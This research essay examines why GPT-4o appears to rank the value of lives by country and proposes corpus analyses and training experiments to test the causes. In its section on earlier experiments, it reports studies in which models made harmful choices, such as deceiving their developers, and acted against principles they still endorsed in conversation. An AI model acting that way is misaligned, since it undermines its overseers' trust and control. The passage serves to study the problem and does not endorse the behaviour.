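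Advice about donations also differs from a choice between lives. The cost argument is that the same money saves more people in Nigeria than in the United States, but the questions put to GPT-4o gave the number of people saved and no costs. A model that applied the argument correctly would value ten Nigerians and ten Americans equally, because the argument depends on all lives counting equally. To get GPT-4o's ranking from this argument, a model would have to keep the conclusion that help should go to poor countries but drop that assumption. Some philosophers hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. That view fits the ranking better, because it would favour the Nigerians even when the numbers are equal.

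Neither argument explains why Japan ranked so far above the United States, since both countries are rich, so written moral arguments can explain at most part of the ranking.

### What example answers teach

Post-training could create a country preference in several ways. Developers write example answers, or generate them with another model, and these may show particular concern for people in poor countries. Raters may also prefer such answers. A reward model learns from their ratings how to score new answers, so training with it would reinforce that preference. Some developers also train models on written principles. The list Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 included a principle that favoured answers less likely to offend people from less rich or less industrialised countries. A model might generalise from avoiding offence to these people to favouring them when asked whose life to save.

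Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four small Llama and Qwen models from the end of pretraining through the later stages. At many points during this training, the models answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training on example answers had the largest effect, and it came early. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written answers to everyday tasks, instead raised the supportive share by 15 points.

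The two collections leaned the same way as the models. Bhatia and colleagues sampled relevant answers from both and found that 72 per cent of those in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers mostly use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, so a model can acquire opinions at this stage without anyone intending it.

They report that the next stage, in which models learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, changed little because the answers in a pair usually differ in style, not stance. This understates their own figures, in which the supportive share on climate change rose by 20 points with one method and 27 with another. When they created pairs of answers that took opposite sides, direct preference optimisation moved the models' stances considerably, while a method that penalises large departures from the earlier model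 barely moved them.

Training can also amplify a lean in the example answers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models, which had only been through pretraining, on survey questions that divide two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied the share of answers that matched one group from 0 to 100 per cent. On the questions covered in training, the models favoured the majority side by more than its share of the answers. They leaned the same way, though less strongly, on questions left out of training. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers roughly matched the proportions in the training answers.

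Post-training could also explain GPT-4o's behaviour. If the example answers used in post-training slightly favoured people from poorer countries, the model could favour them much more when it had to answer with a single letter, and less when it reasoned. The smaller exchange rates reported with reasoning are therefore as consistent with post-training as with an association from pretraining.

Later training doesn't always remove a lean. In the same experiments, a second round of training on a balanced mixture of example answers removed it, but direct preference optimisation with a balanced mixture changed the models little.

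### What reward models score

The published evidence on reward models is harder to connect with GPT-4o's ranking. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Several words for minority groups came near the bottom. They also compared the models' rankings with a ranking of more than 7,000 things, people and ideas that 12,515 people had produced on a website. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st on average in the models'. They suggest that training against harmful answers may be responsible, because the names of minority groups appear so often in text that raters reject.

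These scores probably measure how risky it is to use a phrase, rather than the worth of people. In one reward model, short answers containing "Jews" were among the lowest scoring both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst, which looks like a penalty for mentioning the group at all. Such a penalty has no obvious effect on a question that a model answers with "A" or "B". If the scores did measure the worth of people, they would work against the high value that many models place on non-white lives.

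Developers build reward models from language models, so pretraining can also affect the scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way.

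The team then trained new reward models from both families on identical data. The gap narrowed over about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A pair of reward models from another group still had a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method may have helped to preserve it. A country preference that first appears in post-training could therefore come from pretraining text, through the reward model.

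### Why models from different companies agree

Mazeika and colleagues computed utilities for 23 models over 500 outcomes and found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They suggest shared pretraining text as the cause, but later training could also explain the similarity in at least two ways. Developers use many of the same post-training methods and have similar ideas about what a fair answer looks like. They may also train on the outputs of one another's models. For example, anyone who trains a model on WildChat is using answers from GPT-3.5.

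Values can spread this way even through answers that have nothing to do with values. Liu and colleagues gave pairs of Llama models opposite leanings, had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard test sets, including one of school mathematics problems, and then trained smaller models on those answers alone. They grouped the results in several ways, and in every group the smaller models agreed more with a side when they had learned from the model that favoured it than when they had learned from its opposite. The effect appeared in small Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, and was weakest in Qwen.

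Shared web text could explain why DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-5 value racial groups so similarly, but so could shared norms about fairness, or answers from American models in DeepSeek's training data. The web now contains a lot of chatbot output, so even pretraining on public pages partly means training on other models' output.

It is also unclear how much models agree. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave many models a questionnaire about kinds of moral concern and found that their answers differed, and that more capable models differed more. The contrast between Llama and Gemma also grew with model size. These results need not contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, who found agreement over a mixed list of outcomes. Such agreement is weak evidence that models rank countries in the same order, and so weak evidence that a shared ranking has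 a common cause.

Data from the Center for AI Safety's dashboard could help a little to distinguish between these explanations. It includes the brief reason each model gave before choosing between two countries. The questions are not about lives, but the reasons would show how often models appeal to poverty or past injustice. A stated reason may not be the real one.

### Is the order already in the base model?

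If a base model already values lives in Nigeria above lives in Japan, and lives in Japan above lives in the United States, post-training did not create that order. None of the studies here measured how a base model ranks lives by country, but several looked for related preferences.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest parallel. It found a strong correlation between the political stances in open models' training data and the models' own stances. The correlation was present in most of the base models and persisted through post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) is less directly relevant, because it examines how models recognise moral concerns, not how they rank nationalities. It reports that the internal activity of seven base models already distinguished five kinds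 of moral concern, and that post-training changed these distinctions in ways that varied by model family.

*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) is more relevant to national groups. It measured how likely models were to pick the cultural identity related to a given context, with 0.5 meaning no tendency. Base models scored between 0.51 and 0.55, and post-trained versions between 0.60 and 0.74. The paper concludes that post-training strengthens a tendency base models already have. But a score of 0.51 shows almost no tendency, so in some models nearly all of it came from post-training.

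An older base model gives a different impression. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of GPT-3 in 2021, before OpenAI had done much post-training on it. The model summarised laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures, and its summaries drifted towards American attitudes. They presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel as a case for controlling immigration. The researchers chose and interpreted these few texts themselves, so the examples don't show how common the drift was.

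Johnson and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-3 associated Muslims with violence in 66 per cent of its completions, compared with 15 per cent for Christians. GPT-4o nevertheless valued Muslim lives above Christian ones. Either a hostile association does not lower the value a model places on people's lives, or something in later training outweighed it.

Testing how a base model values lives is difficult because the model may not answer in the required format. Liu and colleagues did not score their base models before post-training, and they note that the example answers teach a model to reply with an option number, as their evaluation requires. A base model that picked the same letter every time would look perfectly impartial once researchers averaged over both orders of the options. *Value Entanglement* (2026) avoids a similar problem with rating scales by reading base models' values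 from their internal activity. Researchers could also briefly train a base model on unrelated A-or-B questions to teach it the format. They would need to write the answers themselves, since answers from another model could transfer that model's values.

The table gives an observation that would favour each explanation over the framing of countries in pretraining text.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
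|---|---|
| Written moral arguments | The order disappears when the question says that both groups are equally well off |
| Example answers or raters' judgements | The base model has no order, and one appears in post-training that matches the lean of the examples or ratings |
| Written principles | The order appears only in versions of a model trained on those principles |
| Training on another model's outputs | Models with different pretraining text share an order after learning from the same model's answers, but their base models do not |

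Pretraining text contains both framing and written moral arguments, so finding the order in a base model would not show which of them produced it. Framing could still be the cause if the base model did not show the order. A base model might associate Pakistan with rescue whenever it continues a news report, but start using that association in choices only after post-training has taught it to answer questions. To check this, researchers could measure the associations in a base model, give it post-training that never mentions countries, and see whether the countries it had most strongly linked to rescue then rank highest.

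## Testing the hypothesis by comparing corpora with model choices

Researchers cannot test the hypothesis on GPT-4o, the model that prompted it, because its training text is secret. They need a model whose training corpus is public. If they used a substitute corpus and its word counts failed to predict the model's choices, the reason could be either that wording has no effect or that the model learned from different text.

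### Models with public training text

Few models can be used for this comparison, because it requires access to their training data. Ai2, the non-profit institute that develops the OLMo models, points out that researchers often get only a model's final weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In its announcement of *Olmo 3*, Ai2 calls a model fully open when its training data, code and weights are all public, and names Stanford's Marin and Swiss AI's Apertus as other examples.

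Olmo 3 has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 updated the larger one to Olmo 3.1 in December 2025. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry records that Ai2 has released the pretraining data. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3*, web pages make up 76 per cent of the data and academic documents 14 per cent. Most of the rest is code and mathematics. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks account for only 0.04 per cent.

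Before training, Ai2 kept only the English documents in its web text and cut them from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates. It then sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality, and repeated some of the better ones. These steps change how often words appear, so researchers should count words in the final mixture, not in the larger pool Ai2 drew it from.

The newest fully open models are much smaller. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, describes five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their training data and 1,707 versions saved during training. Even the smallest scores well above chance on multiple-choice questions, so researchers could probably get usable A-or-B answers from it. The saved versions would show whether a ranking of countries appears at about the same time as the associations that supposedly cause it.

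Because OLMo 2's pretraining corpus is public, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, could search all of it for exact matches of the names of people, places and other things. They then tested the model on common names and on names that appear exactly once. The largest OLMo 2 model correctly answered 80 to 83 per cent of questions about material in its corpus, and about 44 per cent of questions about events after its release. The gap is somewhat exaggerated, because they dropped every question about later events that any of their models answered correctly without being shown the options.

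For rare facts, researchers could often recover the right answer from the model's internal activity even when the model itself got it wrong. Similarly, if words about need in the corpus don't predict a model's choices between countries, the model may have learned to associate a country with need without using that association to choose. Researchers should therefore measure the association inside the model as well.

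### Searching trillions of tokens

The main search tool is infini-gram, which indexes a corpus so that it can count how often any phrase appears. *Infini-gram* (2024) reports that the index takes 7 bytes of storage per token, and that indexing 1.4 trillion tokens takes about two days on one large computer. Counting a phrase then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for its public search service, lists the corpora of several OLMo 2 models, at about 4.6 trillion tokens each, but none for Olmo 3. A team that wanted to search Olmo 3's corpus this way would need about 42 terabytes of storage and, if the time grows in proportion, eight or nine days. OLMo 2 is the easier place to start.

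The service can count how often two words appear within a chosen distance of each other, from 1 to 1,000 tokens. But when a word has more than 50,000 matches, the service estimates the count from a random sample of documents. According to the documentation, a search for two common words, such as "birds" and "oil", can return zero. Nearly every country's name is common enough to cause this problem. A false zero for "Nigeria" and "relief" would look like evidence against the need explanation.

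A safer method would be to use infini-gram to find mentions of each country, download the text around a random sample of them and count the words locally. With 20,000 mentions per country, a set of need words that appears in 2 per cent of passages would turn up about 400 times, which gives a margin of error of roughly 10 per cent. The sample has to be random because the index sorts matches by the words that follow, so neighbouring entries are often nearly identical. Researchers would also have to remove passages about the American state of Georgia, the basketball player Michael Jordan and people called Chad.

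OLMoTrace works in the opposite direction, starting from a model's answer and searching for training documents that contain the same phrases. The software developer Simon Willison asked Olmo 3 about himself and found that none of the documents OLMoTrace highlighted had anything to do with him. OLMoTrace is even less suited to the choices about lives, because an answer of "A" contains no phrase to look up.

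Influence functions are more promising. They estimate how much each training document changed the probability of a particular answer. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how Matlin and Chakraborty estimated the influence of about 5.68 million documents, from 576 categories, on Olmo 3's answers to four standard tests. Answers to questions about social situations depended unusually heavily on literature and other writing about personal relationships. The same method could show whether aid reports, news or philosophy has the most influence when a model chooses to save Nigerians, but not which words in those documents were responsible.

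### From word counts to a regression

A full test would cover about 150 countries, leaving out only those too small to have reliable statistics. It would need three scores from the corpus for each country.

- The need score is the share of passages that link the country's people to danger, hunger, rescue or relief, counting only those in which they receive help.
- The sentiment score is the average tone of the passages, with the country's name hidden.
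- The moral-argument score is the share of passages in which a writer gives reasons for helping people there, such as an obligation or a low cost per life saved.

The comparison also needs the model's choices between countries. If every option saves the same number of people, 150 countries make 11,175 pairs, or 22,350 questions when the model sees each pair in both orders. Researchers do not need to ask them all. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to sets of 136 to 168 outcomes using a median of about 9,100 questions per set.

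The same paper has two checks worth copying. It held out 5 per cent of the pairs and required the fitted utilities to predict at least 85 per cent of the model's choices on them. It also checked that saving more people from a country had a higher utility than saving fewer. A model that fails the second check is not responding sensibly to the question, so its ranking of countries would mean little. When a model's answer was neither "A" nor "B", the paper counted it as half a vote for each option. This makes a model that refuses to answer look indifferent, so researchers should report refusals separately.

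They can then fit a regression, which estimates how utility varies with each score while the other variables stay the same:

$$U_i = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{need}_i + \beta_2\,\text{sentiment}_i + \beta_3\,\text{argument}_i + \gamma_1 \ln \text{mentions}_i + \gamma_2 \ln \text{income}_i + \gamma_3\,\text{mortality}_i + \gamma_4\,\text{conflict}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $U_i$ is the utility of saving people from country $i$, "mentions" is how often the country appears in the corpus, "conflict" is its rate of deaths from organised violence, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the utility that the regression does not explain. If every variable is measured in standard deviations, $\beta_1 = 0.3$ means that a country one standard deviation higher in need words has a utility 0.3 standard deviations higher than an otherwise similar country.

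The explanations predict different coefficients. A negative coefficient on income means that the model values people from poorer countries more.

| Explanation | Need words | Sentiment | Moral argument | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Near zero | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
| Need | Positive | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Moral argument | Near zero | Near zero | Positive | Negative |
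| Knowledge of poverty, regardless of wording | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Negative |

The regression is a weak test of the moral-argument explanation. Philosophers and charity evaluators often write about "poor countries" without naming any. A model that learned from them would favour all poor countries about equally, but so would a model that simply knew which countries are poor. The moral-argument score can only help distinguish these explanations where writers name some poor countries much more often than others.

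### What would count as a null result

If need words had a coefficient of zero, that would count against the need explanation only if the estimate were precise. Suppose the regression explains half the variation in utility. If the other six variables also explain 80 per cent of the variation in need words, which is plausible because poor and violent countries attract aid appeals, the standard error of $\beta_1$ is

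$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{142}} \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{1-0.8}} \approx 0.13$$

where 142 is the number of countries minus the eight coefficients. An estimate of zero would then be compatible with a true effect of up to about 0.26, which is far from negligible. If the other variables explained only half the variation in need words, the limit would fall to about 0.17.

Researchers should therefore decide beforehand how small an effect would count as a failure. If they chose 0.2, an estimate of zero would leave the matter open in the first case but refute the need explanation for that model in the second. They cannot get more precision by adding countries, because there are hardly any left to add.

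A null result is also uninformative if the model values people from all countries about equally, because there is then no preference to explain. Before running the regression, researchers should check whether OLMo 2 or Olmo 3 tends to favour people from poorer countries in forced choices, as GPT-4o does.

Researchers should run the test on the base model and on each later version, since the preference may appear only after post-training. Olmo 3's post-training data are also public, and Ai2 reports that the company Goodfire used them to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

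### A trial with nine countries

A much smaller comparison is already possible because nine countries appear both in GPT-4o's order and in the scores that Köksal and colleagues published for BERT and its training text. The table gives each score with its rank in brackets, where 1 is the most positive or the most often mentioned.

| GPT-4o's order | Country | Tone of the corpus | Sentiment in BERT | Sentences in the corpus |
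|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nigeria | 0.68 (5) | +0.24 (2) | 25,000 (9) |
| 2 | Pakistan | 0.65 (6) | +0.09 (5) | 34,000 (8) |
| 3 | India | 0.70 (4) | +0.23 (3) | 417,000 (3) |
| 4 | Brazil | 0.72 (1.5) | +0.40 (1) | 76,000 (7) |
| 5 | China | 0.63 (7.5) | −0.25 (9) | 359,000 (4) |
| 6 | Japan | 0.61 (9) | −0.09 (7) | 348,000 (5) |
| 7 | Italy | 0.71 (3) | +0.15 (4) | 285,000 (6) |
| 8 | Germany | 0.63 (7.5) | −0.21 (8) | 593,000 (2) |
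| 9 | United States | 0.72 (1.5) | +0.08 (6) | 1,554,000 (1) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from −1 for exactly opposite to 1 for identical:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a country's two ranks and $n$ is the number of countries. For sentiment in BERT, the squared differences are 1, 9, 0, 9, 16, 1, 9, 0 and 9, which add up to 54. The correlation is therefore $1 - 324/720 = 0.55$. For the tone of the corpus the sum is 127. The formula gives −0.06, and correcting for the two ties makes it −0.07.

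GPT-4o's order thus has almost no correlation with the tone of BERT's training text (−0.07) and a moderate one with the sentiment BERT learned (0.55). The second correlation is only weak support for the sentiment explanation, because with nine countries one at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in eight. The first is also very uncertain. Its true value could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.6, and leaving out the United States alone changes the estimate to 0.28.

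The number of sentences mentioning a country in BERT's corpus predicts GPT-4o's order better than either sentiment measure. The correlation is −0.77, so GPT-4o tended to favour the countries mentioned least. This may reflect income rather than rarity, because writers mention countries with large economies more often, and the order of the nine countries by income per person is almost exactly the reverse of GPT-4o's order of value. The regression therefore has to control for both frequency and income, but nine countries are too few to do so properly, because eight coefficients would leave a single degree of freedom.

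The scores also describe the wrong model and the wrong text. BERT dates from 2018 and cannot answer questions about whom to save. Its sentences about nationalities came mostly from Wikipedia, which is a tiny part of Olmo 3's training text, and GPT-4o's training mixture is unknown. Köksal and colleagues scored words for nationalities, such as "German", but Mazeika and colleagues described people as coming from a country. Text containing one form may differ from text containing the other. The trial also cannot test the need explanation, because these countries have no scores for need.

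### When the text reports real suffering

Even with 150 countries and the right corpus, a positive coefficient on need words might not mean that wording influenced the model. Text often links Somalia to hunger because many Somalis have gone hungry. Income, mortality and conflict deaths measure this real need imperfectly, so the need score could reflect whatever they miss. The coefficient could then be positive even if the model's choices depended only on information about actual suffering.

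Researchers could reduce this problem by asking the model to estimate each country's income and mortality, and adding those estimates to the regression alongside the official figures. The model's choices depend on what it has learned about a country's need, which may be out of date or wrong. The regression would still omit forms of need that nobody thought to ask about. It would be more convincing to compare cases with the same suffering but different text about it.

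### Crises with too much or too little coverage

Some crises get far more text than their severity warrants, as the war in Ukraine did compared with Nigeria's conflicts in Chen and colleagues' counts. Researchers could predict the need score for many countries from deaths, displacement and hunger, then subtract each prediction from the actual score. A positive difference means that text about the country contains more need words than expected from its situation. If these differences predict the model's choices, the text probably has an effect separate from the severity of the crisis.

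Ukraine would be a weak test by itself, because writers also described Ukrainians with unusual sympathy and treated the war as a threat to Europe. Comparing types of disaster may be fairer. American television, for example, covered earthquakes far more often than droughts. Suppose two equally poor countries lost similar numbers of people over the past thirty years, one mainly to earthquakes and the other mainly to drought. If news coverage drives the association, the model should favour people from the country hit by earthquakes. But aid agencies write a great deal about droughts, so researchers would have to confirm that the whole corpus contains more need words about that country than about the one hit by drought.

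Eisensee and Strömberg used the timing of the Olympic Games, which is closer to random. That timing is probably useless here, because one missing story hardly changes decades of text about a country.

### Before and after a surge of coverage

Text about Ukraine changed abruptly in February 2022. Köksal and colleagues note that the models they tested predate the refugee wave that followed, and that "Ukrainian" had fairly low sentiment scores in several of the European-language models. Repeating their test on models trained on newer text would show whether those scores rose.

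For choices about lives, researchers would compare the change for Ukraine with the change for other countries over the same period, because models trained years apart differ in many ways besides their text about Ukraine. In an invented example, if Ukraine's utility rises by 0.5 between an older and a newer model while the average for other European countries rises by 0.1, the surge in text about Ukraine explains at most the remaining 0.4.

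However, the suffering increased along with the coverage, so this comparison needs another war with much less coverage. The war in Sudan, which began in April 2023, may be suitable. Sudan's utility should rise by at least as much as the facts about deaths and displacement imply if the model's choices follow those facts, and by less if its choices follow the amount of text.

infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* would help to measure the surge. This related service can search single collections of web pages, including one from early 2025, so researchers could count the same phrases at different dates. The dates are only approximate, because a page collected in 2025 may have been online for ten years.

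A suitable older model is harder to find. The Pythia models learned from the Pile, a corpus that predates the war and that infini-gram can search. But Ai2 says that even the largest Pythia scores around chance on a standard multiple-choice exam, so its choices between countries might be mostly noise. Saved versions of Olmicro from early in training don't solve this, because developers normally mix old and new text and even an early version has seen both.

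### The same country in different languages

Nigeria's income and death rate are the same whether a writer describes them in English or German, but the tone may not be. Köksal and colleagues found that "Nigerian" had one of the higher sentiment scores in their English model and one of the lowest in their German one. Researchers could take advantage of this by comparing each country with itself:

$$U_{i,\text{German}} - U_{i,\text{English}} = \alpha + \beta\,(\text{need}_{i,\text{German}} - \text{need}_{i,\text{English}}) + \varepsilon_i$$

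Anything equally true of a country in both languages, including its poverty, cancels out on the left-hand side. A positive $\beta$ would mean that the model values people more in the language whose texts link their country more strongly to need. Researchers could add the difference in sentiment to the same equation.

Olmo 3 is unsuitable for this test because its web text is English only. Apertus, which was trained on many languages, could be used. But a multilingual model may carry an association from one language over to another, and Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated their questions. A result of zero from Apertus might therefore mean only that the model shares associations across languages. Comparing two models, each trained on a different single language, would give clearer evidence, provided both understood the question equally well.

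### Word lists and repeated tests

Each decision researchers make about the analysis gives them another chance to find the result they expect. Three text scores, four word lists, three distances from the country's name, five models and two stages of training give 360 possible coefficients. If wording had no effect, about 18 of them would pass the usual 5 per cent significance test. A team that reported only the strongest few could make a convincing case for an effect that doesn't exist.

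The best protection is to publish the plan for the main analysis in advance, specifying one word list, one distance and one model. The team could also choose its word list using 50 countries and run the regression on the other 100, though this would reduce precision that is already limited. If the words came from reading articles about Nigeria and Pakistan, the top two countries in GPT-4o's ranking, the list would favour the need explanation from the start.

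People should also read a few hundred passages to catch words on the list that are used in an unrelated sense. A language model could label far more passages than people could read, but it may have the same associations as the model being tested. Hiding the country's name only partly prevents those associations from affecting its labels. If the coefficient disappears when the team removes one word from the list, that word probably explains the result better than need does.

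The 150 countries are not independent evidence. Writers often treat African countries as interchangeable, and models may do the same, so an association with "Africa" could raise a model's valuation of more than fifty countries at once. The regression should therefore also compare countries within the same region. If need words predict a model's preferences among African countries, a general association with the continent cannot explain those preferences.

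### Uncertainty in the utilities

Each utility is an estimate from a limited number of choices, so treating it as exact would make the regression's results look more certain than they are. Researchers can generate many sets of utilities that fit the choices about equally well, run the regression on each set, and report how much the coefficients vary. Since Trhlik and colleagues found that some models rank lives differently when the writing task changes, the choices should come from several tasks.

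Exchange rates are a poor dependent variable for the regression because they exaggerate this uncertainty. An error in the slope of a country's utility curve can change the rate by a large factor. *Utility Engineering* limited the influence of extreme values by using the geometric mean to combine rates across models.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same problem with exchange rates between money-like tokens and other goods, which become infinite when an agent gives the tokens no weight. The paper therefore calculates the rate separately for each plausible set of values and reports the median. For countries, using the utility of saving a fixed number of people avoids the problem, because it doesn't require dividing by a slope that may be close to zero.

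## Testing the hypothesis by changing the training text

A regression on public corpora cannot fully separate the effect of wording from the effect of the real suffering that the text reports. In an experiment, researchers can assign the wording to countries at random and keep the facts the same, so that nothing about the countries themselves can explain a difference in the model's choices.

Researchers can estimate causes without retraining a model. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) used only existing data in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* and concluded that co-occurrence counts influence models' factual answers. Such estimates depend on the assumption that researchers have allowed for everything that affects both the counts and the answers.

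*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted documents in public corpora that contain both a news organisation's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the order in which models preferred the organisations. Since the models' own training text was secret, this could mean that co-occurrence has no effect, that the phrase was a bad choice or that the corpora were poor substitutes for the training text.

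### Earlier experiments

Many of the early experiments concerned gender. Researchers swapped words such as "he" and "she" in the training text, which weakens associations such as the one between "nurse" and "she". *Pythia* (2023) did this in the last 21 per cent of one model's pretraining. *Rewriting History* (2025) ran a similar test on a newer family of models and found that swapping pronouns in documents about stereotyped professions reduced gender bias in both sizes tested. The model with a billion parameters was more biased to begin with and improved more.

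Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further pretrained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and the same three categories of Reddit posts. They scored the models from −10 to 10 on a political questionnaire. Generally, left-leaning text moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift they highlight took RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on social issues after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, but most shifts were small. On social issues, news moved RoBERTa by an average of 0.64 points and Reddit posts moved it by 1.60. The six collections also differ in their topics and facts, so the shifts cannot be attributed to wording alone.

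*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of how a nation is written about. The researchers gave Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on either of the other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

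Because the two sets of news matched in topic and date, the difference between them probably comes largely from how the articles present events, though scripted articles may also include different facts, such as more official successes. The outcome measured was the model's opinion of a government, and a model could have a favorable opinion of a government without valuing Chinese lives more.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training data. The models then answered questions in which an AI could either behave well or do something harmful, such as deceive its developers.

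| Training text | Harmful choices | Harmful choices in scenarios without matching added documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made harmful choices in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the model with unchanged text. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI made more harmful choices than the model with unchanged text before post-training, but fewer afterwards. Tice and colleagues did only one run of each kind, so small differences may be due to chance. Many of the added documents also described an AI making almost the same choice as in the test, whereas a report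 on a flood does not describe a choice about whom to save.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) used less direct documents, which linked concern for animals with good results such as efficiency and innovation but gave no moral commands. After training on about 3,000 of them, Llama 3.1 8B scored 77 per cent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 per cent after training on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after post-training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison is also uneven, because the model learned from 5.12 million tokens of documents but only 0.19 million tokens of answers. The documents also did not rely on association alone, since their template included the claim that well-trained AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings.

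*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used an invented world of trading ships so that a model's earlier associations could not affect the result. Its documents described dispatchers who either followed a charter or maximised profit. The models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles conflicted, a model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 per cent.

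The two versions of the model still endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation. Experiments on countries should therefore measure a model's choices, because its stated principles may stay the same when its choices change.

### Four experiments on countries

None of these experiments changed how text describes a nation and then measured how a model values the lives of that nation's people. The table sets out four experiments that would do this.

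| Experiment | Treatment | Control | Outcome | Result that would count against framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented countries | Documents that present a country's people as needing rescue | The same facts in plain wording | How often the model saves people from each country when the numbers are equal | The model learns the facts and the associations but saves both groups equally often |
| Swapped names | Exchange two countries' names in reports on disasters and aid | Exchange as many names in sports reports | The gap in value between the two countries | The gap changes no more than in the control |
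| No aid documents | Remove charity appeals and aid agencies' reports, but keep factual documents | Remove as many other documents about the same countries | The rank of the countries that appear most in aid documents | They keep their rank |
| No moral arguments | Remove texts that argue for helping people in poor countries, but leave news untouched | Remove as much other philosophy and opinion | How strongly the model favours people from poor countries | The preference disappears |

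### Invented countries in detail

Only the experiment with invented countries fully separates wording from facts, because researchers write everything the model learns about each country. Suppose they invent 40 countries. Half are poor, with an income of $2,000 per person, and 60 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five. The other half are rich, with an income of $40,000 per person, and 4 of every 1,000 children die before that age.

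Each country also has a history, including a flood in March that killed 900 people. Foreign food reached 12,000 people in camps, police arrested 30 looters and the port reopened after nine days. Every document about the flood includes all these facts, but their order and the adjectives depend on the framing.

| Framing | Example |
|---|---|
| Rescue | Foreign food has reached 12,000 desperate people in camps after the March flood, which killed 900. Police arrested 30 looters. The port reopened after nine days. |
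| Threat | Police arrested 30 looters in the lawless aftermath of the March flood, which killed 900. The port reopened after nine days. Foreign food reached 12,000 people in camps. |
| Admiration | The port reopened an impressive nine days after the March flood, which killed 900. Foreign food reached 12,000 people in camps. Police arrested 30 looters. |
| Plain | The March flood killed 900 people. The port reopened after nine days. Police arrested 30 looters. Foreign food reached 12,000 people in camps. |

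Each framing gets ten countries, five poor and five rich. Each framing needs several names because a model might associate an invented name with a real region based on its sound. Researchers should also train four copies of the same base model and rotate the framings, so that each country has a different framing in each copy. They can then compare how the copies value the same country under different framings.

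With 3,000 documents per country and 600 tokens per document, each copy needs 72 million tokens of new text. The number of documents per country is about half the 6,400 that shifted Llama 2's answers about China, and is within the range of exposure at which Merullo and colleagues found that models formed clear representations of facts. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text, as Baines and colleagues did, brings the total to 144 million tokens.

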